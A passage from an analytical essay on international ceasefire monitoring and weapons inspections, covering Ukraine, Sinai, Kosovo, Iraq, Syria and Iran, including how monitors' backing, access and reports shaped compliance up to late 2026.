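The penalty would also have had to exceed what Russia stood to gain. Friedrich and Mackiewicz believe that Russia aimed throughout to end Ukraine's sovereignty. *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War*, a RAND study by Charap, Haberman and colleagues (2025), instead emphasizes that the Minsk agreements did not address Russia's core security concerns, so it had little incentive to comply. On either account, the penalty would have had to be very large. In the months before the 2022 invasion, the United States and the EU threatened Russia with severe sanctions, and it attacked anyway. Russia's leaders may have doubted the threat or expected a quick victory, but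 the episode makes it hard to believe that a sanctions clause would have prevented the war.

Such a clause might still have reduced the daily shelling. One of Friedrich and Mackiewicz's interviewees recalled that Russia often stepped up military activity just before negotiators met. If so, Russia could control the level of violence and was using it to bargain. A moderate penalty could deter a violation that brings only a small advantage at the next meeting.

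Russia probably would not have accepted a stronger mission. The border provision was dropped from the second agreement when Russia had the upper hand, and the participating states did not dare to reopen the mandate, so no one found out exactly how much Russia would have accepted. The OSCE needed Russia's vote to let monitors name violators, but the EU and the United States did not need it to impose sanctions for violations they could infer from the published reports. Some of what looks like a missing enforcement mechanism was a lack of will among governments that could have acted on their own.

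Buchanan and colleagues argue that monitors can also be useful without punishing anyone, and recommend monitoring to build confidence. The mission did better by that standard. It arranged local pauses in the fighting, helped humanitarian work and supported the response after a Malaysian airliner was shot down in 2014. One former official thought it was a good sign that the parties cared enough to argue about the contents of its reports.

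Higher-level communication between the two sides did little to build confidence. Ukrainian and Russian officers had a joint centre for coordinating the ceasefire, but the Russians had stopped taking part by 2017. The political talks had no fixed rules for setting agendas or recording decisions. Russia repeatedly brought up individual violations, even in phone calls between heads of state, which left less time for the political dispute. Friedrich and Mackiewicz conclude that the mission inadvertently stabilized a violent status quo. That may have been better than a larger war in 2015, but nobody can know whether the mission prevented one.

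### Two forces in Sinai

The Sinai peninsula has had one international force that left when Egypt withdrew its consent and another that has stayed for more than 40 years. The first was the United Nations Emergency Force, which arrived after Israel, Britain and France invaded Egypt in 1956. It supervised their withdrawal, then patrolled the Egyptian side of the line with Israel and Sharm el-Sheikh, which overlooks Israel's sea route to the south. Israel refused to host the force, so the operation depended on Egypt's consent.

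For ten years the line was mostly quiet. In May 1967 Egypt sent its army into Sinai and asked the force to leave. The UN Secretary-General, U Thant, agreed because he saw no legal or practical way to keep it there. India and Yugoslavia, which supplied many of its troops, were ready to pull them out. U Thant asked whether Israel would accept the force on its side of the line, but Israel again refused. Egypt then closed the sea route to Israeli ships, and on 5 June Israel attacked.

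The force had about 3,400 lightly armed troops and could not have held off either army. But its departure gave a warning, because Egypt could not prepare for war along the line without first asking the UN to move. The warning came nearly three weeks before the fighting, but no outside power used that time to settle the crisis.

The second force, the Multinational Force and Observers, grew out of the peace treaty that Egypt and Israel signed in 1979. Israel returned Sinai, and Egypt accepted limits on its troops there, with the strictest limits nearest to Israel. Israel accepted limits in a narrow strip on its own side. The treaty called for UN monitors, but the Soviet Union was prepared to veto them, so the United States helped the two countries set up an independent organisation, which started work in April 1982. Its observers check the troop limits at least twice a month, and within 48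 hours if either side asks. The United States has supplied troops since the start and shares most of the cost with Egypt and Israel. In 1979 it also promised Israel in writing to respond to a violation of the treaty with whatever measures it thought appropriate, possibly including military ones.

The treaty changed what Egypt and Israel stood to gain from another war, so American backing, though an obvious explanation for the different outcomes, may not be the only reason for them. Egypt had recovered its territory and could lose it again, and Israel no longer faced a large Egyptian army close to its border. In the theory's terms, the treaty lowered the gain from cheating and raised the value of the agreement before any monitor arrived.

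The years between the two forces offer one clue about how much the treaty itself mattered. After the 1973 war, another UN force separated the armies while American diplomats negotiated partial withdrawals, and from 1976 American civilians ran a surveillance post in the mountain passes. Peace held for more than five years before the treaty, so a few quiet years did not require a full settlement, although both sides could already foresee one.

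American aid to both countries grew with the peace process, and its effect is difficult to separate from that of the other factors that kept the peace. Since 1987 Egypt has received about $1.3 billion a year in military aid, and Israel has received more. In October 2013, after the Egyptian army had overthrown the president, the United States held back part of Egypt's aid for well over a year. Egypt kept observing the treaty, which suggests that its compliance did not depend on each year's payment. But Egypt had good reason to expect the aid to resume, and the dispute had nothing to do with Sinai.

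American willingness to punish a violation has never been seriously tested in Sinai, because neither government has tried to overturn the treaty. The threat of punishment may have deterred them, or they may not have wanted to overturn it. American backing had a much clearer effect when a veto blocked the UN force, because the United States used its money, troops and influence to put another monitor in its place. The treaty itself probably did most to keep the peace.

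### Kosovo under the threat of air strikes

The threat behind the Kosovo Verification Mission was much more explicit. By autumn 1998, fighting between Yugoslav forces and the Kosovo Liberation Army, an Albanian guerrilla movement, had driven more than 200,000 people from their homes. In October NATO authorized air strikes on Yugoslavia. Within days President Slobodan Milošević agreed with the American envoy Richard Holbrooke to accept unarmed verifiers. According to Verjee, Holbrooke preferred "verification" to "monitoring" because he thought it sounded more robust. The mission eventually had more than a thousand verifiers, and NATO supported them with surveillance flights and a force in neighbouring Macedonia that could evacuate them.

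At first the threat worked. Yugoslavia withdrew some of its forces, and many displaced people returned before winter. But NATO was threatening to bomb only Yugoslavia, and the guerrillas had not signed the agreement, though they generally accepted the mission's presence. Guerrillas moved into positions that government forces had left, and the government sent forces back in. Guerrillas who wanted NATO to intervene could benefit from a brutal Yugoslav response. A threat against one party can therefore restrain it while giving its opponent a reason to provoke it, a danger similar to one Meirowitz and colleagues describe.

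In January 1999 Yugoslav forces killed about 45 Albanians in the village of Račak. The head of the mission, the American diplomat William Walker, went there the next day and publicly blamed government forces. Yugoslavia ordered him to leave, then suspended the order under international pressure. Unlike the monitors in Ukraine, Walker attributed a violation when a military alliance was ready to act on it. The killings led to peace talks in France under the threat of force, but the talks failed. The verifiers left on 20 March, and NATO began bombing four days later.

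NATO's threat of air strikes got the mission into Kosovo and gave its accusations serious consequences, but it did not make the ceasefire last. Milošević had consented to the mission to avoid being bombed, so his consent was weak evidence that he wanted peace. The verifiers' presence also made the threat harder to carry out, because NATO could not easily bomb while more than a thousand unarmed people were within reach of Yugoslav troops.

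### How monitoring can prompt violations

Verjee argues that monitors can give the parties reasons to violate a ceasefire. He advised the mediators in South Sudan and helped to set up the body that oversaw the country's peace agreement before the government expelled him. His research covers Kosovo, South Sudan, Sri Lanka and Ukraine, and draws on archives and interviews with nearly 100 former monitors. He accepts that ceasefires generally last longer when they are monitored, but thinks researchers have neglected the harm monitoring can do.

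Verjee proposes four mechanisms. The first is signalling. When monitors are there to report an attack, a party can use it to send a message to foreign governments and mediators as well as to the enemy. A party unhappy with negotiations might shell an empty field because it knows the monitors will report the shelling. Violence can also influence how monitors work. Shooting in one district may draw patrols away from a road that a party wants to use.

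The third mechanism is testing what monitors can detect. A commander who wonders whether a camera covers a bridge at night can send a truck across and check whether it appears in the next report. Finally, a party can use a small violation to find out whether it will suffer *audience costs*, meaning the political damage from having others learn what it did. If a well-documented violation brings no response, the party learns that it can go further. Backing matters most for this last mechanism, because a quick response to the first small violation would discourage the next one.

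Verjee developed these four mechanisms in theory and did not test them on cases. His work on monitors' reports in Kosovo and South Sudan comes closer to a test. In February 1999 the verifiers in Kosovo noted what appeared to be preparations to demolish roads and bridges on two highways. They expressed no outright concern for another month, and the preparations continued. In South Sudan in October 2022, soldiers denied monitors access to a site at Wunaliet. The monitors reported that they had last visited 20 months earlier and that nobody had answered their letter of complaint. Any commander who read the report could see that monitors rarely came and that little happened when soldiers refused them access.

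Reports can also make compliance easier. The Kosovo agreement promised verifiers full freedom of movement but did not mention prisons. In January 1999 the mission asked both sides for access to all their detention sites, and in February the guerrillas let it into one. The specific request had given the guerrillas a simple way to show cooperation.

These examples show what the parties could have learned, but not that they acted on it. The Kosovo mission never published its daily reports, so the parties knew only what the verifiers told them or what leaked. The interviews were with monitors, but only the commanders could say why they had opened fire. Verjee's argument about drones and cameras in Ukraine is more convincing, because a soldier will shoot at a camera more readily than at a person, and the camera would not have been there without the mission. But many of these extra violations did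 little harm in themselves, so they may have raised the count without bringing a wider war much closer. None of this research estimates how many violations monitoring causes or prevents.

### Plans for the next ceasefire in Ukraine

In early December 2026 Ukraine still had no general ceasefire to monitor. *Ukraine Is Ready for a Front-Line Ceasefire. What Stands in the Way?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) reports that talks in Abu Dhabi in November failed because Russia demanded all of the Donbas, including the part that Ukraine holds. Later that month President Vladimir Putin refused even to discuss a truce on energy facilities or in the Black Sea, citing a Ukrainian strike on the bridge to Crimea, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Coalition of the Willing calls on Russia to accept winter energy truce*. On 4 December, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert,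 2026) reported that the European Commission considered Europe, Ukraine and the United States fully aligned for talks with Russia.

Ukraine's partners plan to divide the work they once left to the OSCE. The leaders of Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Ukraine set out their proposals after a summit in Berlin, in a *Joint Statement* (Bundesregierung, 2026) published on 19 November. The United States would lead ceasefire monitoring and verification. A separate European-led force, with American support, would reassure Ukraine and help to rebuild its army. Participating countries could also make a legally binding commitment to respond to a new Russian attack, subject to their national procedures. Friedrich and Mackiewicz had recommended a similar division, with unarmed monitors observing the ceasefire and armed troops guaranteeing it.

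This plan would avoid the need for agreement among the OSCE's 57 states, and the organisation is poorly placed to do the job anyway. In Report's *OSCE crisis reflects wider decline in multilateral diplomacy, Cassis says* (2026), the Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, says that four of the five permanent members of the Security Council sent no minister to the OSCE's December conference. He thinks the organisation's work depends above all on the political will of the United States and Russia.

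European governments are also working on a sanctions "snapback", according to Nowakowsky (2026), in *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism*. A snapback restores sanctions lifted under a deal if the other side breaks the deal. This would give Russia something to lose from a particular violation, which the 2015 sanctions did not. Much would depend on who decides whether a violation is serious enough. EU sanctions normally need the agreement of every member state, so a single government could block a snapback that required a new vote.

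The length of the front is another problem. Charap and colleagues put it at about 3,300 kilometres and calculate that, at past missions' ratio of 100 peacekeepers per kilometre, monitoring it would take roughly 330,000. They therefore want to use drones, satellites, tethered balloons and ground sensors for much of the monitoring, and want an agreement that treats interference with them as a violation. Russia and Ukraine already watch the front closely with their own equipment, so a neutral monitor would add little to what they know about each other. But it could give outsiders an account that didn't come from either army.

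The Ukrainian and Russian armies have already tried joint monitoring on a small scale. During a humanitarian operation in the town of Oleshky, drones from both sides watched a local truce, with representatives of Ukraine, Russia and the United States present. In UNN's *Ukraine, the US and Russia have developed a ceasefire mechanism*, the Ukrainian negotiator Davyd Arakhamia says that officers from the three countries had earlier drafted a detailed document on monitoring a ceasefire. The Oleshky operation was too urgent to test those procedures fully, and Ukraine wants to try them in the next one. Such trials could show what Russia will accept in practice, though a brief local truce offers much less temptation to cheat than a ceasefire along the whole front.

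Verjee and Sticher want any new mission to have explicit authority to name violators, along with a joint commission where the two armies could deal with minor incidents. Russia would have to consent to monitors on the territory it holds. Its consent is not needed for a European force in Ukraine or for European sanctions, but it can refuse a ceasefire that includes them. On 29 November the Kremlin's spokesman accused European governments of obstructing peace and criticized their plans to send troops. Western negotiators may therefore face pressure to give up the naming of violators or the snapback to get Russia to sign. Friedrich and Mackiewicz advise Ukraine and its partners to decide beforehand which terms they cannot do without, and to be ready to walk away if Russia refuses them.

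## Case histories of weapons inspectors: Iraq, Syria and Iran

Russia could bargain over every monitor who came to Ukraine, but Iraq could bargain over very little in April 1991 because a US-led coalition had just driven its army out of Kuwait. In Resolution 687, the UN Security Council made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and anything it could use to make a nuclear weapon. The Special Commission would verify most of this, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world, would handle the nuclear work.

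### Iraq: inspection after a defeat

The inspectors could go anywhere without notice, fly their own helicopters, question staff and take away documents. They were backed by an embargo on Iraq's oil, which the Council had promised to lift once it agreed that Iraq had disarmed. American and British aircraft also patrolled much of the country and could bomb it at short notice.

Iraq declared part of its chemical arsenal and some of its missiles, but denied having a biological weapons programme or trying to build a nuclear bomb. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying away equipment for enriching uranium. In September another team found documents on the design of a nuclear weapon, and Iraqi troops held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days before letting them leave with the papers.

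The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme embarrassed the IAEA, which had been inspecting the country for years. Part of the programme had been in buildings at a research centre that IAEA inspectors regularly visited. They missed it because their job was to check the material Iraq had declared, and they had little authority to look elsewhere.

By 1998 the Special Commission had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. It also uncovered the biological programme, mostly through accounting, but this took four years even though the inspectors had nearly unlimited rights and were backed by an embargo. Iraq had imported about 40 tonnes of the medium that laboratories use to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and could not explain where it had gone. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced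 biological agents, but admitted putting them in weapons only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected that August.

In 1991, Iraq had also made the mistake of secretly destroying many of its undeclared weapons, hoping to hide that it had ever had them, and keeping few records. When it later said that these weapons no longer existed, it was mostly telling the truth but could not prove it. The inspectors could compare what Iraq had imported and produced with what they had seen destroyed, but they could not tell whether Iraq had destroyed or hidden the rest.

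#### How intelligence damaged the inspections

The Special Commission had no spies or satellites, so it depended on governments that did. The United States lent it a U-2 reconnaissance plane, and several countries supplied analysts and information. From 1996, inspectors carried equipment to intercept the radio traffic of the units moving weapons documents from place to place. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that American intelligence had also used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military for its own purposes, partly by hiding devices in the Commission's remote monitoring system without telling the Commission's leaders.

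The units that hid the documents also guarded Saddam Hussein, so anyone who learned how Iraq concealed its weapons also learned how it protected him. In the worked example's terms, Iraq's exposure cost rose as the inspectors improved. American and British aircraft bombed some of these units' barracks and headquarters in December 1998. Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying for years, usually when it had something to hide, but the reports showed that the accusation was partly true. They also gave France, Russia and China a good reason to insist on replacing the Commission.

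#### How the Council split

By then the Council had stopped acting together. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that the United States did not accept that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. The embargo was meant to give Iraq a reason to comply, but after her speech it seemed that Iraq could comply and still remain under sanctions. In October five of the Council's 15 members, including China, France and Russia, abstained on a resolution that threatened Iraqi officials with a travel ban. Iraq expelled the American inspectors soon afterwards.

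UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated access to Saddam Hussein's palaces in February 1998, but the arrangement lasted only until August. Iraq ended all cooperation with the Commission in October, then backed down in November when American bombers were already in the air. A month later the Commission's chairman reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. The inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Iraq then kept inspectors out for almost four years.

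#### Why correct findings did not prevent a war

The inspectors came back in November 2002 because the United States was preparing an invasion. The Council voted 15 to 0 for Resolution 1441, which gave a new commission under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix immediate access to any site, including the palaces, and warned of "serious consequences". Between late November and mid-March, Blix's teams carried out over 700 inspections. They found no stockpiles, but they did find that a new missile exceeded the range limit, and Iraq destroyed about 70 of them under supervision.

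On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He also reported that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. Both statements were right. After the invasion an American-led survey group searched Iraq for more than a year and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. It found only chemical munitions left over from before 1991.

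Blix reported that Iraq had not accounted for quantities of anthrax and nerve agent, but he warned against concluding that they still existed. He asked for months more to settle the matter. The American and British governments had their own intelligence, which was wrong, and treated every gap in the accounts as evidence of concealment. Overthrowing the Iraqi government had been official American policy since 1998, and the troops waiting in Kuwait could not stay there indefinitely. France and Russia argued that the inspections were working. When the United States and Britain could not find enough votes to authorise the war, they withdrew their draft resolution and invaded Iraq without it.

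The divided Council could therefore withhold legal approval but not stop the invasion. Probably no report from Blix would have prevented it either. A threat gives a government a reason to comply only if compliance would remove the threat, and by March 2003 probably nothing short of Saddam Hussein leaving power would have satisfied Washington.

### Syria: a threat that nobody carried out

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. A UN team was already in the city investigating earlier allegations, and within weeks it confirmed that sarin had been used. Its mandate allowed it to determine whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them.

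The United States blamed the Syrian government and prepared air strikes. Russia, Syria's main ally, then proposed an alternative, and on 14 September the American and Russian foreign ministers agreed on a plan. Under the plan, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, declared an arsenal it had only recently admitted having, and handed it over for destruction. President Bashar al-Assad avoided the strikes, kept his conventional forces, and lost much less than he might have in an attack.

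The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspectorate, ran the operation with the UN. Its inspectors could visit every site Syria had declared and any other site that a member state had named as part of the programme. The UN Security Council made Syria's obligations binding in Resolution 2118, but punishing a breach would require another resolution, which Russia could veto.

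The work went fast for a country at war. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By the end of October 2013 it had destroyed its equipment for making more and loading them into weapons, and by June 2014 the last of the declared chemicals had left the port of Latakia. An American ship neutralised the most dangerous chemicals at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest.

#### What Syria had not declared

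Syria's declaration was incomplete, and the inspectors suspected this early on. Syria added several facilities to it in 2014, including one for the poison ricin, and kept amending it for years. OPCW inspectors also found traces of nerve agents and related chemicals in places where Syria had not reported any. The OPCW repeatedly told its members that it could not consider the declaration accurate and complete.

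Chemical attacks also continued. Many involved chlorine, which Syria did not have to declare because the chemical has ordinary industrial uses. But in April 2017, sarin killed scores of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The inspectors probably could not have found a hidden stock of sarin during a civil war without good intelligence about where to look. The 2013 agreement still removed most of what Assad had, so later attacks were probably smaller than they could have been.

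#### A veto on naming the culprit

In 2015 the Council, with Russia's support, created a Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. It found that the Syrian government had carried out three chlorine attacks and the attack at Khan Shaykhun, and that the armed group Islamic State had used mustard agent twice. Russia disputed the findings against its ally and vetoed proposals to extend the investigators' mandate, once in October 2017 and twice in November. The mechanism then closed.

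Russia's veto had closed down one body that assigned blame for attacks, but the other members got around it through the OPCW's own conference, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 the conference voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation attribute attacks itself. Its investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for several more attacks, including the chlorine attack on the town of Douma in April 2018. Russia could still shield Syria from penalties in the Security Council, where in February 2017 it had already vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks. The conference could do little more than suspend Syria's voting rights, which it did in 2021.

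The United States, acting alone, fired 59 missiles at a Syrian airbase after the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun. The strike did not prevent the attack on Douma a year later, after which the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites.

#### Access after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government had no reason to protect his secrets and good reasons to want foreign recognition, so it invited the OPCW in. The organisation's director-general visited Damascus in February 2025, and teams followed from March. The OPCW reported that more than 100 sites missing from the old declaration might have been part of the programme. Its inspectors visited some of them, took samples, collected thousands of documents and interviewed people who had worked in the programme, but by the end of 2025 they had not established how much of the arsenal Assad had kept.

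War had also complicated the search. In the days after Assad fled, Israel bombed places where it believed chemical weapons might remain, and the OPCW warned that such strikes could destroy evidence.

### Iran: how nuclear safeguards work

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers must put all its nuclear material under IAEA *safeguards*, the agency's system of accounts and inspections. Iran's safeguards agreement dates from 1974. Under these agreements, a state reports how much material it has and gives the agency the designs of its nuclear plants. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, check the plants against the designs, and use seals and cameras to confirm that nothing moves between visits. If the seals are intact, inspectors don't need to measure everything again. They call this unbroken record *continuity of knowledge*, and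 if it is broken they have to do a new count.

After its failure in Iraq, the agency drew up an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit places a state has not declared. A separate rule, modified Code 3.1, requires a state to report a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. Without these rules, a state can comply with most of its formal duties while building something the agency does not know about. Iran built its first large enrichment plant, at Natanz, in secret until an opposition group exposed it in 2002, and the agency learned of a second, at Fordow, only in 2009.

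The IAEA has no power to punish. If its board of 35 governments finds a state in non-compliance, the board can report that state to the Security Council. The board has some room for judgment because, as *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* points out, governments have never agreed on what counts as non-compliance. The board reported Iran in 2006, and when Iran refused to stop enriching uranium, the Council imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions.

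### What the 2015 agreement added

In July 2015 Iran made a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, enough for power stations but far below the roughly 90% that weapons need, and to keep only about 200 kilograms of it. In exchange, the other parties lifted their sanctions over its nuclear programme.

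Iran also accepted more monitoring than any other country had at the time. It applied the Additional Protocol and let the agency watch its uranium mines and the workshops that made *centrifuges*, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. If Iran refused access to a suspicious place, a commission of the eight parties could order it to let inspectors in by five votes, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block an order. The whole process could take no more than 24 days. The monitoring was also cheap. In its last estimate before the arrangements lapsed, the IAEA (2025) put the cost of this work and the Additional Protocol at €10.4 million a year.

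The agreement also prevented a permanent member of the Security Council from using its veto to block the return of sanctions. Any party that believed Iran was seriously breaking the deal could notify the Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution. This was the original snapback, which European governments now want to use against Russia.

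The deal had no such protection against the United States. President Donald Trump left it in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, although the IAEA had consistently reported that Iran was staying within its limits. Trump argued, according to KBC's *UN nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, that the deal did too little to prevent Iran from building a bomb. Iran waited a year, then began to exceed the limits one at a time. Iran's delegation told the Security Council, according to the United Nations, that the American withdrawal caused everything that followed.

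Iran cut back inspections more slowly than it broke the limits on its nuclear program. In February 2021 it stopped applying both the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1, and it closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors, but they continued to visit its enrichment plants. By the spring of 2025 they could still say how much enriched uranium Iran had, but not how many centrifuges.

### Strikes, withdrawal and the last figure

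On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had not explained signs of nuclear material at several undeclared places. Iran told the agency the same day that it had another enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to go there on 13 June, according to Libnanews (2026). That morning Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and killing its military leaders and nuclear scientists. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month. In early July an Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency.

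Almost everything outsiders can say about Iran's uranium is based on information from the week of 13 June 2025. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June 2026 report by its director general, Rafael Grossi, puts Iran's stock of enriched uranium on that date at 9,874.9 kilograms, nearly 50 times the 2015 limit. Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that, and the agency estimated the other 8 from Iran's declarations and how the plants had been running.

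The IAEA assumes that a state needs about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, for one bomb. At 60% enrichment, 440.9 kilograms of uranium contains about 265 kilograms of it, which is why the stock is commonly said to be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. That would take little work, because most of the effort goes into removing the other isotope at the start, and uranium at 60% has already had about 99% of the enrichment work that weapons-grade material requires. The agency therefore normally checks such material every month.

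The figure is historical, since the bombing may have destroyed or buried part of the stock and Iran may have moved some of it. Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the agency estimated that a little over 200 kilograms remained at Isfahan, with more at Natanz. In commercial satellite images, the agency had seen vehicles going in and out near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. It had asked Iran to let inspectors in, but Iran refused.

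| What inspectors would have to check | When they last could |
|---|---|
| Bushehr nuclear power plant | October 2026 |
| Stock of enriched uranium | June 2025, partly by estimate |
| Heavy water research reactor at Khondab | May 2025 |
| Workshops that make and assemble centrifuges | February 2021 |
| Undeclared places, under the Additional Protocol | February 2021 |
| Enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan in June 2025 | never; the agency doesn't know exactly where it is |

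Some of this knowledge will be hard to recover even if Iran reopens every site. Inspectors could weigh whatever uranium Iran showed them, but if it came to 350 kilograms, they would have to decide whether the other 90 had leaked away in a collapsed tunnel or gone to a hidden workshop. Blix faced the same kind of gap in Iraq, which had destroyed weapons without documenting it. The centrifuges are a worse problem, because nobody outside Iran has counted how many it produces since early 2021, and a small plant with a few hundred advanced machines would be enough to enrich the 60% stock to weapons grade.

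Satellites help a little. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no sign of rebuilding at the bombed plants, but that "nothing replaces access", according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*. The lack of construction at Natanz is reassuring about that site, but it doesn't rule out work at a plant whose location Iran has kept secret.

### A partial return, then another war

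In late August 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback. On 9 September, during the 30-day countdown, Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume at all sites, including the bombed ones. The sanctions returned at the end of the month, although Iran, Russia and China said the procedure was invalid.

The IAEA (2025) reported in November that inspectors had returned to many of the sites the bombing had missed. No inspector reached a bombed plant under the Cairo agreement. On 20 November the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding precise information about the uranium, and Iran declared the agreement over the same day.

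In February 2026 the United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva, with Grossi there to advise on verification. The second round was on 26 February. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the first strikes of the war killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026). The agency again stopped all its inspections.

A ceasefire followed in April, and in June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran's enriched uranium would be diluted in place, with the IAEA supervising. Within days, the two governments disagreed about whether this allowed inspectors to visit the bombed sites. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said visits would have to wait for a final agreement and practical steps to lift all sanctions. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, and the United States resumed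 its attacks, accusing Iran of breaking its commitments on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) contrasts this with 2006, when the Council responded to the board's report with binding demands and then sanctions. This time Russia and China joined Iran in condemning the referral. When the Council met on 27 October to hear Grossi, both countries voted against the agenda. They lost by 11 votes to 2 because the veto does not apply to procedural votes, but either could veto any penalty. The snapback had already been used, so the Council had no automatic penalty left.

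The Iranian news site Tabnak published Grossi's next report, of 13 November, in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The agency had kept announcing inspections at several plants, but Iran had admitted it only to Bushehr. Grossi encouraged Iran to consider gradual technical steps that would let inspectors return. According to Arab News, the agency still could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted. This finding concerns what the agency can verify and falls well short of an accusation that Iran is building a bomb.

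### Two explanations for the lost access

Iran says the attacks ended normal inspections. In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, its ambassador to the IAEA, Najafi (2025), said the damaged sites were probably contaminated inside, the attackers were threatening to return, and Iran could not safely send in even its own technicians. He complained that the four Western governments behind the resolution never mentioned the attacks, although one of the four had carried out some of them.

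Iranian officials also suspect that inspections would help the attackers. In November 2026 Gharibabadi said that Iran would give no access to the damaged sites until its conditions were met and the war was definitively over. He said the request to inspect them was probably meant to measure how well American weapons had worked. Such a measurement would also show which targets needed another strike. In September Iran had accused Grossi of supplying arguments for the war in his reports.

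The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this stonewalling. In their joint statement to the September board, they argue that no technical or safety obstacle remains and that a state cannot suspend its safeguards obligations (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). At the November meeting, they added that the agency had been unable to track the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

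The fear that inspections will help attackers choose targets is reasonable. The Iraqi inspections did help intelligence agencies, and an honest public report that 200 kilograms of uranium lay behind a certain tunnel door would be useful to anyone planning to bomb the site. There is less evidence that IAEA inspections guided the strikes of June 2025. Natanz and Fordow had been publicly known for years, after opposition groups or foreign intelligence exposed them. The agency also could not have revealed the exact location of the newest plant at Isfahan, because Iran never told inspectors where it was.

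But Iran's explanation doesn't cover everything it has refused. It has kept inspectors out of a research reactor and laboratories in Tehran, although the 2025 strikes did not hit them and inspectors could still visit them that autumn. In June 2026 it let inspectors into Bushehr, where an attack that spring had damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel and has little to do with making bombs, so Iran gives away almost nothing by opening it. Iran also closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors more than four years before the first air strikes on Natanz.

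The Western account also leaves out Iran's reasons to fear further attacks. The IAEA has called the situation created by the attacks unprecedented, and one of the governments assuring Iran that it is safe to reopen its sites had attacked it within the previous few months. On 3 November Iran drew the agency's attention to continuing American threats against its nuclear facilities. Even a government that intended to keep its uranium for peaceful uses might hesitate to show where it was, so Iran's refusal is weak evidence of whether it plans to build a weapon.

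### When force opened access and when it closed it

The threat of military force won inspectors access three times, in Iraq in November 1998 and 2002 and in Syria in 2013. Each time, a government that had been refusing gave way before the threat was carried out. When bombing did take place, as in Iraq in December 1998 and March 2003 and in Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, the inspectors left for their own safety. After the 1998 bombing, Iraq kept them out until it was threatened with invasion in 2002. Iran has not yet let them back into any of the bombed plants.

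This is partly because a threat is useful only while the target can still avoid it. After an attack, the host has already suffered much of the penalty for refusing inspectors, so it has less reason to admit them. It also has more to hide from them, such as what survived and where it is now.

Assad gave up his declared weapons and the United States called off its strikes, so other governments could see that he had benefited from complying. Iraq admitted inspectors in 2002 and was invaded anyway. Iran was first attacked on the day inspectors were due at Isfahan, and was attacked again two days after a round of negotiations. Whatever the attackers' motives, Iran now has little reason to believe that opening its sites would protect them.

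The 1991 war in Iraq led to the most intrusive inspections of the three cases, but the coalition had destroyed much of Iraq's army, and the Security Council was united behind an embargo that would last until Iraq disarmed. The attacks on Iran badly damaged its nuclear plants but did not give the attackers control of the country. The strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018 were too limited to change inspectors' access much either way, and inspectors reached Douma a week after the 2018 strikes.

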